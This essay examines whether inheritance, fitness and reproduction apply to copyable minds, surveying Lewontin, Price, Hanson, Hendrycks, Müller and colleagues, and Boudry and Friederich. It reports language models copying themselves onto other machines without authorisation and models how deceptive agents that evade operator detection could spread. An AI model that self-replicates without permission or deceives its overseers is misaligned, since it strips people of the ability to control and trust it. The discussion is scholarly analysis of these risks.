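# Whether evolutionary concepts such as inheritance, fitness and reproduction apply to copyable minds

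## Copyable minds and the basic terms of evolutionary theory

A copyable mind runs as software, so anyone with access to the hardware can read out its complete state and duplicate it. The term covers AI systems and emulated human brains, though the latter do not exist yet. The owner of such a mind could save, pause or edit it, run several copies at once, or combine two versions into one. Nobody can do these things to an animal. Biologists developed the central concepts of evolutionary theory, including inheritance, fitness and reproduction, for animals and plants, which mostly have a single body, die once and begin life as something like a seed or an egg.

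Writers disagree about how far evolutionary concepts apply to copyable minds. Some hold that natural selection will act on these minds much as it acts on bacteria. Others expect something closer to dog breeding, since somebody decides which minds to copy. Some think that whole groups of copies compete and evolve, and others think that exact copying lets people steer or stop evolution. All of them use the same few biological terms.

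### Emulations and AI systems

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular brain. It aims to match the brain's biological components and internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, according to the executive summary printed in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. Building one would require researchers to record the brain's activity, reconstruct its wiring and model the result digitally. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the adult human brain at about 86 billion neurons, against roughly 140,000 in a fruit fly and 300 in the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Scientists can already map every synapse (connection between neurons) in the worm, but the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes such a map for a human as far beyond present technical and economic means. A map alone is also not enough, since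 simulating the worm was still an open problem in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025). Brain emulation is therefore still a hypothetical technology, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away".

AI systems can already be copied, but we need to specify what is being copied. The *weights* of a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots and AI agents, are a long list of numbers set during training and usually left fixed while people use the system. A running *instance* is a computer process that has loaded the weights and is working on a task. Many thousands of instances can use the same weights at once. Each instance also builds up a *memory*, which consists of the text of the conversation so far and any notes and files it has written and can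 read back. If the user closes the instance and deletes the memory, the weights are unchanged and whatever the instance had learned is lost. To preserve it, someone has to keep the memory or train the weights further.

Temperament, skills and memories would be harder to separate in a brain emulation. A brain stores much of what it learns in the strengths of its connections, so the emulation's nearest counterpart to a model's weights would change from hour to hour, and a single file would hold all three.

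A *saved state* is an inactive record from which someone can restart an instance. For an emulation, it is a snapshot of the whole brain. For an AI system, it has to include the weights and any memory the instance had built up, because the weights alone would restart the system as it was at the end of training. A *lineage* is a mind together with everything copied or derived from it.

### The case of mind A

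An imaginary case combines most of the difficulties. Mind A works for a firm. On 1 January an operator creates the first saved state of A and starts three instances from it, which are identical for a moment.

The first instance spends the spring learning contract law, and the operator saves it again, creating a second saved state that includes this knowledge. The operator edits the second instance to make it less inclined to argue with instructions. In the summer, the operator merges the first and second instances into one that knows contract law and argues less with instructions. (Engineers can already merge some AI models that share an ancestor by averaging the models' weights, but merging emulations is speculative.) The third instance does routine work for a few weeks, and the operator deletes it without saving it. The first saved state remains on a disk, and by the following January it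 has been unused for a year.

A biologist taking a census would ask how many offspring A has had, which of them are alive and who their parents are, and none of these questions has an obvious answer. The three instances could be A's children or just A in three places. The merged instance has two immediate predecessors that were the same mind six months earlier. The idle file isn't dead, but it also isn't doing anything that a living thing does.

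### What natural selection requires

The standard starting point is a short list of conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin drew out of Darwin's argument. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, held that a population will evolve by natural selection while three things are true of it:

1. Variation: its members differ in their traits.
2. Differential fitness: members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
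3. Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in the relevant way.

The 1970 paper states the third condition as a correlation between the fitness of parents and that of their offspring. Lewontin's 1985 version requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Most people now mean this later version when they refer to "Lewontin's conditions". The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes it in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of his *Philosophy of Biology*.

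Lewontin pointed out that the list specifies no mechanism of inheritance, genetic or otherwise, so anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules to ecosystems. He described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules, supplied with raw materials and a copying enzyme, evolved without any organism around them. When the experimenters added a substance that inhibits copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes, so the mutant took over. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The list also does not mention a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster, so selection among copyable minds does not require a shortage of hardware, for example.

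Some of the words need more explanation.

*Heredity* is a matter of degree. Biologists measure it as heritability, roughly the slope of the line that predicts the offspring's trait from the parent's. If the slope is 1, the offspring of two different parents differ, on average, by as much as the parents do, and if it is 0, they don't differ on average.

*Fitness* means success in contributing to later generations, but biologists use the word in at least two senses. Realised fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually has. Fitness as a propensity is the number it would be expected to have, given its traits and surroundings. An organism with an even chance of ten offspring or none has an expected number of five, but its realised fitness will be ten or zero. The propensity sense lets a biologist say that the fitter of two animals had fewer offspring because of bad luck. Godfrey-Smith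 regards this sense as optional, since someone who believes only in realised fitness can still believe in natural selection.

*Reproduction*, in the broad sense, is the making of a new individual by one or more parents of the same general kind. Theories of reproduction differ on what "making" and "new" require, and both words are hard to apply to copying a file.

In *artificial selection*, a breeder chooses which animals or plants reproduce in order to promote a trait, such as milk yield. In *natural selection*, variants that do better in their surroundings leave more descendants without anyone choosing them, and the population shifts. The operator in A's firm looks like a breeder. A mind that earned money, rented its own computers and copied itself onto them would look more like a case of natural selection. Intermediate cases are possible, since Godfrey-Smith holds that a process can be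 more or less Darwinian.

An *adaptation* is a trait that has become common because of what it did for those who had it. Complex adaptations, such as eyes, evolve in many steps. Selection cannot produce the next mutation, but by making the half-finished version more common, it creates more chances for the next useful mutation to occur. An operator could likewise make a great many copies of one promising variant of A in an afternoon. But if the copies are exact and stay exact, selection has no new variation to work on until somebody edits one or some of them learn different things.

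### Replicators, interactors and the unit of selection

*Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a herd of deer to illustrate the question of what selection acts on. Some deer outrun predators better than others and leave more fawns, which also tend to be fast. It is natural to say that selection acts on the deer.

Richard Dawkins argued in the 1970s that genes, rather than organisms such as deer, persist across generations. A deer dies, and because it reproduces sexually, none of its fawns is a copy of it. Dawkins introduced the word *replicator* for "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) sets out the three properties he gave successful replicators: longevity, fecundity and fidelity. Longevity is how long a DNA sequence persists through its copies,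 since no single stretch of DNA lasts very long. Fecundity is the rate at which copies appear, and fidelity is their accuracy. A gene that helps deer run fast can score well on all three, but on Dawkins's account the deer itself is only a vehicle for its genes.

The philosopher David Hull thought the word "vehicle" was too passive. He proposed *interactor* for an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and so causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. In the herd, the genes are the replicators and the deer are the interactors.

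Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors eased a long dispute because it meant both sides could be partly right. Dawkins, and George Williams before him, had held that all evolution comes down to competition between genes. Critics such as Stephen Jay Gould replied that gene frequencies record the result without explaining it, because it is the whole deer that escapes the wolf. The encyclopedia's article on units of selection now separates four questions that people had confused: which entities interact with the environment, which replicate, which benefit in the long run, and which end up with the adaptations. Godfrey-Smith, who used to find Hull's scheme helpful, now thinks it a mistake. Lewontin's conditions require only a population whose members vary, inherit and differ in reproductive success. Replicators are one way to get inheritance, but evolution can happen without them.

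A small calculation in the encyclopedia's article on replication supports him. Parents of size 0.75 have three offspring each, and parents of size 1 have four. Their offspring average 0.85 and 0.9 respectively, so heritability is only 0.2. If the two kinds of parent start out equally common, average size still rises from 0.875 to about 0.879, so selection can have an effect without faithful copying. One could reply that inexact inheritance is a kind of mutation mixed in with selection, and that the replicator account describes what selection does on its own. If so, exactly copied minds would come closer to that pure case than deer could.

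For an AI system, the weights seem to be the replicator and a running instance the interactor, because the instance's performance affects how many people go on to run those weights. With an emulation, one thing can fill both roles, because the operator can copy a working instance along with everything it has learned. Dawkins refused to count organisms as replicators because sexual reproduction breaks them up every generation and because they cannot pass on changes in their structure. Neither reason applies to A's first instance, which studied law and kept what it learned in the second saved state. Something like the first reason does apply when instances are merged.

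### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a way to write down evolutionary change that makes no assumption about what is evolving. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, dealt mainly with genes but added an example in which nothing reproduces. If students with higher IQs are likelier to finish a course, the same mathematics gives the difference in average IQ between those who enrol and those who complete it. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives, the equation is

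Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is each parent's value for some trait, and z̄ is the population average. Each parent's fitness, w, is its share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so average fitness is always 1. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The first term on the right is *selection*, the covariance between trait and fitness, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second is *transmission*, the average difference between parents and their offspring, with fitter parents counting for more.

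Suppose a firm holds two saved states. Instances of the first work 10 hours before they ask for a break, and instances of the second work 20, so the average of the two is 15. The operator then starts one instance of the first and three of the second, which raises the average to 17.5. Because the copies are exact, the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole rise of 2.5. If the operator also edits every new instance so that it asks for a break 4 hours sooner, selection still contributes +2.5, but transmission contributes −4, and the average falls to 13.5. Large enough edits can thus move a population against the direction of selection.

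The selection and transmission terms can also cancel, which is a problem for Lewontin's 1985 claim that his conditions are sufficient for evolution. Godfrey-Smith adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon with four asexual individuals, two large (size 2) and two small (size 1). One way to fill in the numbers is to give the large individuals three offspring between them, two large and one small, and the small individuals a single small one. Size varies and is heritable, and the large individuals reproduce more, yet the next generation again has two large and two small members. Selection adds 0.25 to average size and transmission subtracts 0.25.

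Price's equation is an identity, so it predicts nothing without further facts. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner answers that someone learning the game needs to know what counts as winning, and that the equation defines selection in a way general enough for any subject matter.

To apply the definition, an analyst must still decide who descends from whom. In Gardner's derivation, every offspring has exactly one parent. Sexual species fit if the analyst counts sperm and eggs instead of whole animals, but A's merged instance didn't come from such units, so the analyst would need a rule for splitting it between its two predecessors. Godfrey-Smith notes that the link from ancestor to descendant can also be mere persistence. The idle file would then count as its own descendant, once for every period it survives.

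### Biological regularities that copying breaks

Biologists can usually leave certain facts about organisms unstated. Copyable minds do not obey them.

- **One body per organism.** In *Individuals*, another chapter of the same book, Godfrey-Smith describes evolutionary biology as increasingly "a counting science", which worked out its mathematics on creatures like humans and fruit flies, where counting is easy. Some plants already cause trouble. What looks like a grove of aspens may be hundreds of trunks on one root system. Mind A causes more, because its three instances share no root and began with the same memories.
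- **Irreversible death.** When a deer dies, its chance to reproduce is over. When the operator deletes A's third instance, a few weeks of experience disappear, but the first saved state can yield another instance at any time. A lineage of copyable minds dies out only when the last running instance and the last usable file are both gone.
- **Offspring that start undeveloped.** Most large organisms pass through a single cell on the way to the next generation. Growth then starts afresh, and a small mutation at that stage can alter the whole body. A copy of an adult mind is an adult from its first second. It needs no childhood, and an editor who wants to change it has to work on a finished mind.
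- **Learning lost at death.** The immune system shows how strict this rule normally is. Over a lifetime it produces and selects ever better antibodies, and nearly all of that improvement dies with the body. In some species mothers hand a little of it on, but the young soon clear it away as their own defences develop. A's second saved state keeps a whole spring of legal study intact for every later copy. This depends on somebody pressing save, however, and what the third instance learned went the way of the antibodies.

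## The case that natural selection applies to copyable minds

Copyable minds could meet all of Lewontin's conditions despite differing from nearly every animal, because the conditions do not require a body, a childhood or death. People who expect such minds to evolve argue that the minds will differ from one another, copies will resemble their originals, and some minds will leave more copies than others. They conclude that the population will fill up with the minds that leave the most copies, along with whatever traits those minds happen to have.

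Selection can change a population of copyable minds without anyone intending it. Suppose only one mind in a million agrees to be copied, and its lineage doubles every month while the number of other minds stays constant. After twenty months, that lineage makes up about half of the population. To prevent this shift, an operator would have to copy every mind at the same rate or remove the differences between them, and persuade every other operator to do the same.

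According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), AI models already meet the conditions for evolution because developers copy them, vary their parameters and training data, and tend to reuse the variants that perform well. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger from AI evolution is still some way off, but he writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection works just as well in computers as in carbon-based life.

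Some theorists would relax the conditions further by dropping the requirement of reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations as a proof of concept that populations can evolve without reproducing, because interactions with the environment change the mix of variants over time. On that account, mind A's first saved state could take part in selection just by staying on its disk while operators delete other files.

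### Evolution inside computers

Programs far simpler than minds have already evolved. Around 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which short programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long and only measured its own length, claimed a block of free memory, copied itself there and set the copy running. He made the copying slightly unreliable, but he didn't give the programs a goal or score them. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest ones and those that made errors.

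Parasites soon appeared. One kind had lost its copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. That left it only 45 instructions long, an advantage because shorter programs take less time to copy. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that hosts evolved resistance. Hyperparasites then evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also evolved, but cheats later invaded them.

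Avida, a later platform, keeps each program in its own protected memory and gives it extra processor time for doing logic tasks, which lets it copy itself faster. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami (2003) used Avida to test whether mutation and selection could build a complicated function from scratch. They started 50 populations, each with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but not do any logic. They rewarded nine logic functions and gave the largest bonus for the hardest, EQU, which checks whether two inputs match bit by bit. The shortest version of EQU that they managed to write by hand used 19 instructions.

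EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. The researchers then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a bonus, and it evolved in none of them. Programs in both sets varied, inherited traits and reproduced at different rates, but the simpler functions earned a bonus only in the first set.

Tierra and Avida show that selection does not need biology, and that parasitism does not need intentions, since a program of 45 instructions can't intend anything. They are much weaker evidence about minds. Ray had to add copying errors, because computers normally copy files exactly. He also designed his programming language so that a randomly altered program would often still run, which is not true of most software. A program in Tierra does almost nothing except copy itself, so nearly any change to it affects how fast it copies. A mind does many things that don't affect how many copies it leaves.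 The people around a mind can also see what is happening and change the rules, which nothing inside Tierra could do.

### Wages and the population of emulations

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what selection might do to human minds once people could copy them. He assumed that researchers would learn to emulate brains before they learned to design human-level AI. Employers would then still need human skills, but could get them from copies.

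Copying a trained worker is far cheaper and quicker than raising one, so the population of emulations (Hanson called them "uploads") could grow as fast as factories could make hardware for them, if someone paid.

To see who would agree to be copied, Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who does not care either way about having copies of herself. Somebody offers to pay for a copy that would start with nothing, while she keeps her job, spouse and possessions. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. With high enough wages, she might agree even if the copy had to start in debt for its hardware.

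In a made-up example, contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, running an emulation costs $5,000, and this lawyer would accept life on $20,000. She keeps agreeing to be copied until the extra lawyers push wages down to $20,000. A second, equally good lawyer would accept $8,000, so she keeps agreeing after the first has stopped. Wages fall to $8,000, the first lawyer's copies lose their work, and a large share of all contract lawyers are now copies of the second. Even if most lawyers find the idea repugnant, Hanson's argument needs only a few who don't, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up.

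The population of emulations could stop growing because wages fell so low that almost no capable emulation thought another copy worth making, or because wages fell to the bare cost of staying alive and productive. If values stayed fixed, Hanson thought, the first limit would apply, because few people today would work at subsistence level. But he expected values to change, since the people who accept harsh terms are the ones who would be copied. Soon the typical emulation would value life even when it is hard or short. Investors would speed this up by finding and lending to such people, because they are the most likely to repay.

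Hanson expected that, over many rounds of copying, selection would favour lineages that earn the highest long-term return on what they spend, whether on new copies, new skills or rest. Emulations that are reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind, as would those that copy themselves wildly for company, though the latter would grow numerous for a while. He also expected selection to favour a relaxed attitude to death, so that an emulation about to lose its hardware would see this as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

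In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson developed this into a detailed forecast in which competition brings wages down to roughly the full cost of running an emulation, including its hardware, power and cooling. He expected most emulations to be copies of fewer than about a thousand humans, all exceptionally productive and willing to work most of their waking hours. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* lists faster hardware and repeated copying as reasons why emulations might become very powerful. Faster minds would also go through more rounds of copying each year.

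The wage argument is persuasive if copying is legal, cheap and open to anyone who can get a loan. Hanson accepted that politics might prevent this, but he thought a ban would only delay the outcome unless there were a world government or strong agreements between countries. He pointed out that a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make in order to protect its price. In a remark in *Racing Toward The Spike*, he also noted that someone who limited their copying might turn a small nest egg into a fortune. So the typical emulation could be poor while some of the richest lineages had very few members.

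It is less clear how much evolution this scenario involves. At first, selection only sorts through people who already exist, making the most willing and able of them very common without producing a new kind of person. Hanson acknowledged that once the most extreme of the original people dominate, further change can go only as fast as values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. In Avida, by contrast, selection produced a function that the ancestor lacked.

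Copyable AI systems have also arrived before brain emulations, which is not the order Hanson expected. A developer doesn't need to find a language model that will accept low wages, because the developer owns the model and can train it to do the work. Selection among AI systems therefore has to work through the choices of the firms that build and use them.

### Competition between AI systems

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks natural selection will apply to AIs. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he considers Lewontin's conditions for natural selection one at a time. He expects variation because there will be many AI agents, their users will want different things, and a varied group of systems often makes better decisions than a single one. An army and a retailer, for example, will adapt the same base model in different ways.

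Heredity, which Hendrycks calls "retention", requires only that each generation be somewhat like the last. Developers can copy a model, modify it, or use it to produce training data for its successor. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because its developers reuse the architectures and datasets that worked before. Hendrycks defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates. Accurate and efficient systems will propagate more, but so will systems that only appear useful or are so entangled in a company's operations that nobody wants to switch them off.

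Hendrycks then argues that the winners will tend to be selfish. An agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that will never break it. The extra options will occasionally be profitable, so firms that use the first agent will tend to beat firms that use the second. Some developers may succeed in building safe and altruistic systems, but on this view others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

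Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system has any selfish intent. He also counts AI systems that are altruistic towards each other but not towards humans as selfish. This makes part of the conclusion true almost by definition, since selection favours whatever spreads a system's information. Even an honest, useful product spreads its information when it sells well. The other part of the conclusion, that success will come at human expense, could turn out false, depending on what the people who deploy AI systems reward.

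Evolution has produced plenty of cooperation among animals, so one might hope that it would do the same between AI systems and humans. Hendrycks considers several mechanisms and expects them to fail or even backfire:

- **Reciprocity** works when each side can repay the other. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer, and Hendrycks thinks humans will have little to offer to much more capable AI systems. Those systems may still cooperate with each other.
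- **Kin selection** favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the cost to the helper. Humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI system. If kin selection operates at all, it will lead AI systems to favour one another.
- **Group selection** favours groups whose members help each other. Unless humans add something to a mixed group, a group made up only of AI systems will outcompete it. Chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop and are vicious towards others.

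The kinship argument seems right, but it gives a reason to expect indifference to humans rather than hostility. The reciprocity argument is weaker, because humans currently supply the electricity and hardware and decide which models to run, so AIs depend on us far more than we depend on ravens. Hendrycks answers that competition will push people to hand these decisions over, first for routine work and eventually for strategy. His prediction therefore depends on that handover happening.

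He does have some evidence of where competition is taking AI development. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, was much stronger and much harder to understand, and large language models are harder still to understand. Developers repeatedly gave up transparency for better performance. This shows that competition can make AI less safe, but a system that is hard to understand is not necessarily selfish.

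Hendrycks also rejects the reply that developers, like breeders, can select for good behaviour. He argues that developers have little real choice when they pick the most competitive agent because rivals are doing the same, and that nearly all commercial AI development is therefore already a kind of natural selection.

### Breeders, ecosystems and evolvable AI

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher made a related case in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Unlike Hendrycks, they distinguish between two scenarios. In the *breeder* scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the *ecosystem* scenario,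 selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

Breeding of this kind is already routine. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve the instructions given to language models by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Tierra is an example of the other scenario, in which fitness functions are "emergent, rather than human-determined", a phrase that Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes from the paper. Avida is closer to breeding, since the experimenters chose which functions to reward. Müller and his co-authors expect selfish replication in ecosystems to lead reliably to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation.

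The researchers consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but not safe. Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at escaping, but AI developers breed for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive the people in charge of it. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that evade the control, as antibiotics have selected for resistance in bacteria.

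The paper also gives reasons to expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do. A mutation in Tierra changed a single instruction, and most mutations in nature are similarly small. An AI developer can add a working ability in one step, for example with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model to change what it can do. Developers can also merge models, or write what a system has learned back into the weights that its successors inherit. Müller and his co-authors compare these methods to horizontal gene transfer, in which one bacterium picks up a ready-made resistance gene from another. They add that a language model could work out what abilities it needs in order to replicate, then search the internet for suitable code.

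Their boldest claim is that evolvable AI might be a new *major transition*. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced this term in 1995 for rare reorganisations of life, such as the origin of complex cells. Those cells probably arose when a bacterium began living inside another microbe and, eventually, neither could reproduce alone. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), critics complained that the original list of eight transitions lacked a unifying theory, and many biologists now reserve the term for the appearance of a new population of evolutionary individuals.

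Müller and colleagues point to several signs of a major transition in AI, including growing complexity, new forms of heredity such as adapters and merges, and teams of agents that begin to function as units. They acknowledge that AI has not crossed two thresholds, since humans still maintain the systems and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution. Open Forum notes that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. Agent teams also fall short of the biological standard. A bacterium that has become part of a complex cell can no longer reproduce on its own, but anyone with access to a model in an agent team can copy it without the rest of the team.

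The Brighter Side reports the April paper as saying that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. By July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry were more worried that the ecosystem scenario was close. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they cite one experiment in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt, and another in which language models exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines without authorisation. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities. But if a system can copy itself without permission and its copies vary, selection can begin without a breeder.

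### How strong the selection is and what it favours

Hendrycks writes that since natural selection is assured once the basic conditions hold, only its intensity remains in question. That intensity can vary widely even when Lewontin's conditions are fully met. Suppose a selfish variant starts out as one in every thousand AI systems. If it leaves twice as many copies per generation as its rivals, it will make up half the population after about 10 generations. If it leaves 1% more, it will take about 700 generations to reach half.

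The speed of selection also depends on how long a generation lasts. Hendrycks suggests that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes. At one generation a minute, even the variant with a 1% advantage would reach half the population in about 700 generations, or just under 12 hours. However, selection can't act on a difference between two variants until that difference has affected how many copies they leave. If firms need six months to find out which of two agents serves them better, 700 generations would take 350 years, and both agents would be obsolete long before then.

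A lack of variation would also slow evolution down. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. Hanson's emulations would have this problem, because once copies of one lawyer have taken over contract law, few differences are left to select among.

Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits selection favours, and the selection term in Price's equation can be positive, zero or negative for any given trait. Suppose that honest agents leave two copies each, while deceptive agents look 20% more productive and leave 2.4 unless their operators catch them, in which case they leave none. If operators catch one deceptive agent in ten, the deceptive agents average 2.16 copies and deception spreads. If operators catch one in four, the average is 1.8 and deception declines. At one in six, both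 types average two copies and selection favours neither.

This example also illustrates the most convincing part of the warning about imperfect control, which is that the chance of getting caught will not stay fixed, because the deceptive agents that are hardest to catch leave the most copies. A detection rate of one in four might fall below one in six over several generations, even if operators tested as carefully as before. This would happen only if agents differed in how detectable they were and passed those differences on, and if operators improved their tests too slowly to keep up. Müller and colleagues expect operators to struggle, because they can test complex systems only by watching how they behave, and rare catastrophic failures may not show up in testing.

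Nobody has yet measured these quantities in real AI systems well enough to settle the matter. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful, but point out that regulators have no reproducible way to tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Müller and his co-authors answer doubts about timing with the precautionary principle, arguing that governments should act before the evidence is complete if the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. That may be a good reason to act while the strength of selection is uncertain, but it is not evidence that selection will be strong.

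## The case that the process is closer to breeding

Pugs and wolves both come from populations that met Lewontin's conditions. The pug's ancestors varied, passed on their traits and left different numbers of puppies, even though people chose which dogs would mate. So if copyable minds also meet the conditions, they could still turn out more like wolves or more like pugs. In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are more like pugs, at least so far. The paper is mainly a reply to Hendrycks and does not discuss brain emulations.

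### How Darwinian a population is

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treated Lewontin's conditions as a minimum. A *paradigm* Darwinian population, such as a species of finch, also has the features that let natural selection build complex adaptations. A *marginal* one lacks some of those features or barely meets the conditions. Boudry and Friederich cite most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but don't mutate. Empires are another example, since they grow and shrink without clear offspring.

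Godfrey-Smith compared populations along several dimensions, and five of them are useful here.

*Fidelity of heredity* is the accuracy with which offspring resemble their parents. A cell copying its DNA initially gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair reduce this to at most about one in 10 billion. A human cell has roughly 6 billion pairs of letters to copy, so it averages less than one lasting error per copy. Computers can check a copied file against the original and fix any difference, which brings the error rate close to zero. Paradigm Darwinian evolution needs occasional copying errors, but copying a mind this way would produce almost none, so new variants have to come from learning or editing.

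*Abundance of variation* is high in finches because of mutation and sex. The first emulations would vary only as much as the people whose brains researchers had scanned, and if Hanson is right, most later ones would descend from fewer than a thousand of those people. Only a few firms train large AI models from scratch, so the models' weights also vary little, but users adapt each model in many ways by giving it different instructions, tools and memories.

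The *smoothness of the fitness landscape* is how gradually fitness changes as a design changes. If each possible design is a point on a map and its fitness is the height of the ground, a population on smooth ground can climb by small steps, while on rugged ground a small change often causes a large drop in fitness. A neural network's performance changes fairly smoothly with its weights, and training relies on this because it adjusts the weights a tiny amount at a time. But the number of copies can change much more abruptly. If a large firm always runs whichever model scores highest on its tests, an improvement of a tenth of a point could take a model from no copies to a million.

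*Competition*, in Godfrey-Smith's sense, is how much one individual's reproduction reduces everyone else's. It is slight among bacteria with abundant food. It is severe among Hanson's lawyers, because a cheap copy takes every contract it wins from another lawyer. AI models compete for customers and chips, but a firm may also keep an expensive model for hard problems and a cheap one for routine work.

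The last dimension is *dependence on intrinsic traits*. A fast deer has more fawns because of its speed, but a deer killed by lightning leaves none for reasons unrelated to its traits. Mind A's instances are closer to the lightning case. They were identical on 1 January, and the first left a saved state while the third left nothing because the operator gave them different work. Competing AI models differ in quality, but their numbers also depend on price, marketing and which one comes preinstalled on a phone. The more these outside factors matter, the less selection can improve the minds.

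Nobody has quantified these dimensions for copyable minds, and it isn't obvious how to combine them. Populations far from the paradigm also don't always change slowly. A population of emulations with near-perfect heredity and fierce competition could change very fast, even if selection produced nothing new.

### Foresight and domestication

Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers share improvements across lineages. Animals mostly inherit only from their parents, so their lineages stay separate after they split. AI developers borrow ideas from rivals and build on models that other firms have published. If one lineage finds a better way to plan, the others can adopt it within months, and the first lineage loses its lead instead of replacing them. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection weakens as lineages mix. This seems only half right, because sharing may just move the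 competition from whole models to the parts they have in common. Bacteria also swap genes, and antibiotic resistance spreads faster as a result.

They consider foresight the most important difference. A deer doesn't get a mutation for speed because it needs one, whereas an aircraft designer knows enough physics to predict which changes will help and can replace a whole wing at once. AI developers understand their systems less well, but they still choose what to try. In Price's equation, such directed changes belong to the transmission term, which can outweigh selection. This happened when the operator edited every new instance to ask for a break sooner.

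Foresight matters even more in deciding which variants to keep, because breeders can favour traits that would be a handicap in the wild. People bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked someone. AI developers will probably try to weed out models that deceive or seek power, which should put those traits at a disadvantage too. On this view, Hendrycks began with Lewontin's definition, which covers both breeding and selection in the wild, but his predictions hold only for selection in the wild. He had set the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but they think the distinction is crucial to which traits result.

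Whether breeding is separate from natural selection or a special case of it is mostly a question of words. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon's view that "artificial selection is just one type of natural selection". Darwin drew heavily on breeders' experience, and *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026) argues that he meant it as evidence for his theory and not just as an illustration. He also described an intermediate case, "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed without planning to, by keeping the animals they like best. A good deal of selection among AI models may be unconscious in this sense. Someone who switches to a more agreeable chatbot may help shape the next generation of chatbots without trying to.

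Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* when humans control its reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and gave rise to it. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Not all biologists would accept this test. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out that domestic species have emerged from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. But it matters who controls the copying of AI systems, whether or not human control counts as domestication.

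Domesticated minds are not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill efficiently while controlling every copy. One could still call the winners of domestication "selfish" in the technical sense. Breeders' taste fully explains cocker spaniels' floppy ears, but one could also say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing them. Boudry and Friederich therefore think we can't infer from this kind of selfishness whether the dog, or the AI system, will be selfish in the ordinary sense.

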